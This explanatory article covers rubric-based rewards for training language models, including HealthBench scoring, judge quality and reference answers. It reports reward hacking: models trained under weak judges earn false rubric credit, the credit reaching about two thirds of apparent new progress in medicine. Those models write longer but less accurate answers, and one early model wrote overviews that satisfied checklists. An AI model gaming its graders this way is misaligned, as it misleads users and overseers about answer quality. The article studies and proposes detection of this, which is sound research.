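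The checklist judge was less accurate than the reward model at predicting preferences on RewardBench, but more useful for some kinds of training. It was also better than the plain judge at noticing obvious failures. When a user asked for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the plain judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. The checklist judge gave them 95 and 0.

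Even with the checklists, early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied many of the items. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the answer to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and suit its context.

### Turning criteria into a score

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians. It has 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is nervous about starting insulin. An answer earns seven points for safety monitoring and six for addressing her fear of needles, but loses eight for making up clinical information. The score is the answer's total points divided by the maximum possible.

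*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula for the score, which adds points for every fault the answer avoids, then divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

Suppose the rubric for the museum letter gives +5 for linking the applicant's experience to the job, +3 for fitting on one page and −4 for naming an employer she never mentioned. One letter makes the link but runs to two pages and invents the gallery job. Its scores are

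HealthBench: (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8

Mahmoud and colleagues: (5 + 0) / (5 + 3 + 4) = 5/12

The numbers look very different, but the two formulas always rank answers to the same prompt identically. Let P be the total of the positive weights and N the total size of the negative ones. If an answer earns G positive points and commits faults worth F, its HealthBench score is h = (G − F)/P. The other score is

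m = (G + N − F) / (P + N) = (P × h + N) / (P + N)

For this rubric, m = (8h + 4)/12, so m rises whenever h does.

| Letter | HealthBench | Mahmoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the link, one page, no invented job | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the link, two pages, no invented job | 5/8 | 9/12 |
| Makes the link, one page, invented job | 4/8 | 8/12 |
| No link, one page, no invented job | 3/8 | 7/12 |
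| Makes the link, two pages, invented job | 1/8 | 5/12 |
| No link, two pages, no invented job | 0 | 4/12 |

The second formula makes the reward gaps between letters a third smaller, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising β by half. Standard GRPO removes this difference by rescaling the rewards for each prompt. P and N vary from one rubric to another, so two chatbots may rank differently under the two formulas when their scores are averaged over a whole benchmark.

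The weights matter more than the formula. With these weights, a polished letter that invents a job scores 4/8, while a dull, honest one scores 3/8. A developer who thinks no amount of polish should make up for an invented job would have to set the weight for inventing one below −8, so that every letter with the lie scored lower than every letter without it.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

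Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested whether rising rubric scores meant better answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then compared the judges' verdicts with those of a panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the starting model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

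Every 25 training steps, the team identified the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met on 300 test prompts. They then calculated the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In the medical run with the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off, and by the end about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept most or all of its improvement. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but the share of false credit rose by about as much.

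These figures are cautious because they require all three panel models to reject a criterion. But the panel can also be wrong. On other answers, its members' agreement with medical and science experts scored 79–81 out of 100, only a few points above the weak judge's 75–76.

The false credit took three main forms, and a letter could earn it in any of these ways:

- The rubric asks for a past job and an achievement in it, but the judge accepts the job alone. Such partial matches made up 36% of cases.
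- The rubric asks why the applicant wants to work in a museum, and the judge infers a reason that the letter never gives (35%).
- The rubric asks for experience of handling cash, and the judge accepts any mention of shops (29%).

The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Running a panel of frontier models throughout training may be too expensive for a developer, so the team also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy learned to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the time the panel's score peaked, whereas the training reward did not reveal the problem.

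### When the rubric leaves something out

A strong judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original. The panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

Ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The overall rating fell by 1.02, and answers became nearly three times as long. The science model trained with the strong judge came closest to matching its starting point, but won only 37.6% of comparisons with it when the rubric wasn't used.

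In the rubrics the team analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that claims were true. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead someone. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault and accuracy criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

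The criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench also favour inclusion, though less strongly, with 76.1% of the weight on it. Inspect Evals reports that physicians writing without AI scored 0.13 on the benchmark, compared with 0.49 for models from April 2025. Some of that gap may be due to how much the models write. Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing criteria about faults made no difference to their HealthBench score, but this is weaker evidence that the removal is harmless if the benchmark gives such faults little weight.

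The 78.4% figure may overstate the overall preference because the judges working without the rubric were told to count false claims, to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, and to rate conciseness among other qualities. Judges with other instructions might have liked the longer answers more, and no people took part in these comparisons. But few patients would want less accurate answers in exchange for more complete ones, so the drop in factual correctness is worrying either way. The team did not test whether adding more penalties would fix the problem.

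### Whether a better judge trains a better model

Plesner and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about judges in September 2026. They screened 52 models, selected 12 as judges, and used them to train Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models' answers to new questions, using the rubrics from HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions.

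Agreement with these frontier models did not reliably identify the best training judge. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 on HealthBench when trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 when trained with Grok. The agreement measure counts every criterion equally, but the reward weights them, and GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount would therefore do no harm.

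Gemma 4 26B, an open model, came within 0.010 of the best judge's result on average. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks with it cost 45 cents, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the team picked Gemma after seeing how well the trained models did, which a developer choosing a judge in advance could not do. Choosing the cheapest judge that reached 80% accuracy led to a larger average gap of 0.027, and 0.062 on HealthBench's mixture of hard and easier questions.

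Training with a very weak judge could leave a model worse than before. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest Qwen model fell well below its starting score. A judge with fairly good agreement could also do damage, as when the eight-billion-parameter model collapsed with its untrained copy as the judge.

These findings are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, who also found that a bad enough judge does damage and that a cheap judge is not necessarily bad. The two studies differ mainly in what their evaluations could detect. Plesner and colleagues tested their models with the same kind of rubric they had trained on, so a fault in the rubrics would have raised both the training reward and the test score. If Mahmoud and colleagues had used only judges given the rubric, they too would have reported a clear success, with the trained model winning on 85.8% of prompts.

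It is unknown whether the models trained with Gemma were worse in ways the rubric missed, because nobody compared them with their starting points by any measure other than a rubric, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. Their results are good evidence that a developer can save money on grading if the rubric is sound.

### Adding criteria during training

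A policy trained on a fixed rubric also has a long time to find gaps in the rubric. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in creative writing, where the reward from a fixed rubric rose steadily but the win rate over the original model stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

Their alternative starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. For each criterion, a frozen copy of the starting model compares every pair of stories in a group, and a story's reward is its share of wins. The comparisons get harder as the stories improve, whereas marks on a fixed scale eventually bunch together near the top.

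The resulting model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original four-billion-parameter model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a test of short fiction judged by a language model, it won 73.9% of comparisons with the original, while a model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%. On another writing benchmark, the two scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3. The human preference result is encouraging because it doesn't depend on the rubric, though it measures only which stories people like.

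### What a developer can read and change

A developer can inspect a rubric before training and see that it rewards, for example, three separate disclaimers. With a reward model, the developer might notice the same preference only after the chatbot had started adding disclaimers to everything. OpenAI had to compare rewards across many datasets to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. A written criterion rewarding creature metaphors would have been easier to spot, although a judge applying a vaguer criterion, such as "playful", could have introduced the same bias.

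Rubrics are also easier to correct. If letters start to include invented jobs, the developer can add a penalty and retrain the model without paying labellers for thousands of new comparisons. Viswanathan and colleagues made this kind of correction when they added their requirement about addressing the request directly.

Somebody still has to choose the criteria and their weights. If careers advisers disagree about whether a summer job at a till counts as "retail experience", writing down an answer exposes the disagreement but does not settle it. A rubric could express the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour. But in the main training runs of Gunjal and colleagues and of Viswanathan and colleagues, a language model wrote the rubrics, so the model's standards for a good answer largely determined the reward.

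### Giving the judge a reference answer

Models used as judges agree with people more often when they have a good answer to compare with. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on five collections of human judgements. With an answer from GPT-4o as a reference, the judges chose the same answer as people 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% using the team's own instructions without a reference. Earlier prompts that supplied a reference but gave little guidance on using it reached only 74–75%, so the instructions mattered too.

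The team then used reference answers from the stronger DeepSeek-V3 to train two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate these answers, then used them as references to judge pairs of their own answers, and trained on the choices with DPO. On average, they scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard than models that judged their own answers without references. The results were about as good as those from training with ArmoRM, a dedicated reward model. Since both benchmarks use language models as judges, some of the gain may reflect preferences common to those judges.

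Reference answers may also explain much of rubrics' success. In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Models rewarded with marks out of ten scored 23.9%, compared with 31.7% when the marking used a reference answer and 35.9% when the reward came from rubrics based on a reference. Adding the reference alone therefore accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Models trained with rubrics written without a reference scored 32.0%, and those trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%.

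A reference answer could also counter the tendency of rubrics to reward longer answers. Shi and colleagues told their judges to discourage material that went beyond the reference, whereas a rubric made up mostly of things to include does little to penalise extra material. But a reference shows only one way to answer well. A tax calculation that differs from a correct reference is probably wrong, but an excellent cover letter might look nothing like the example. If a model wrote the example and invented a gallery job in it, the judge could mark down an honest letter for leaving the job out.
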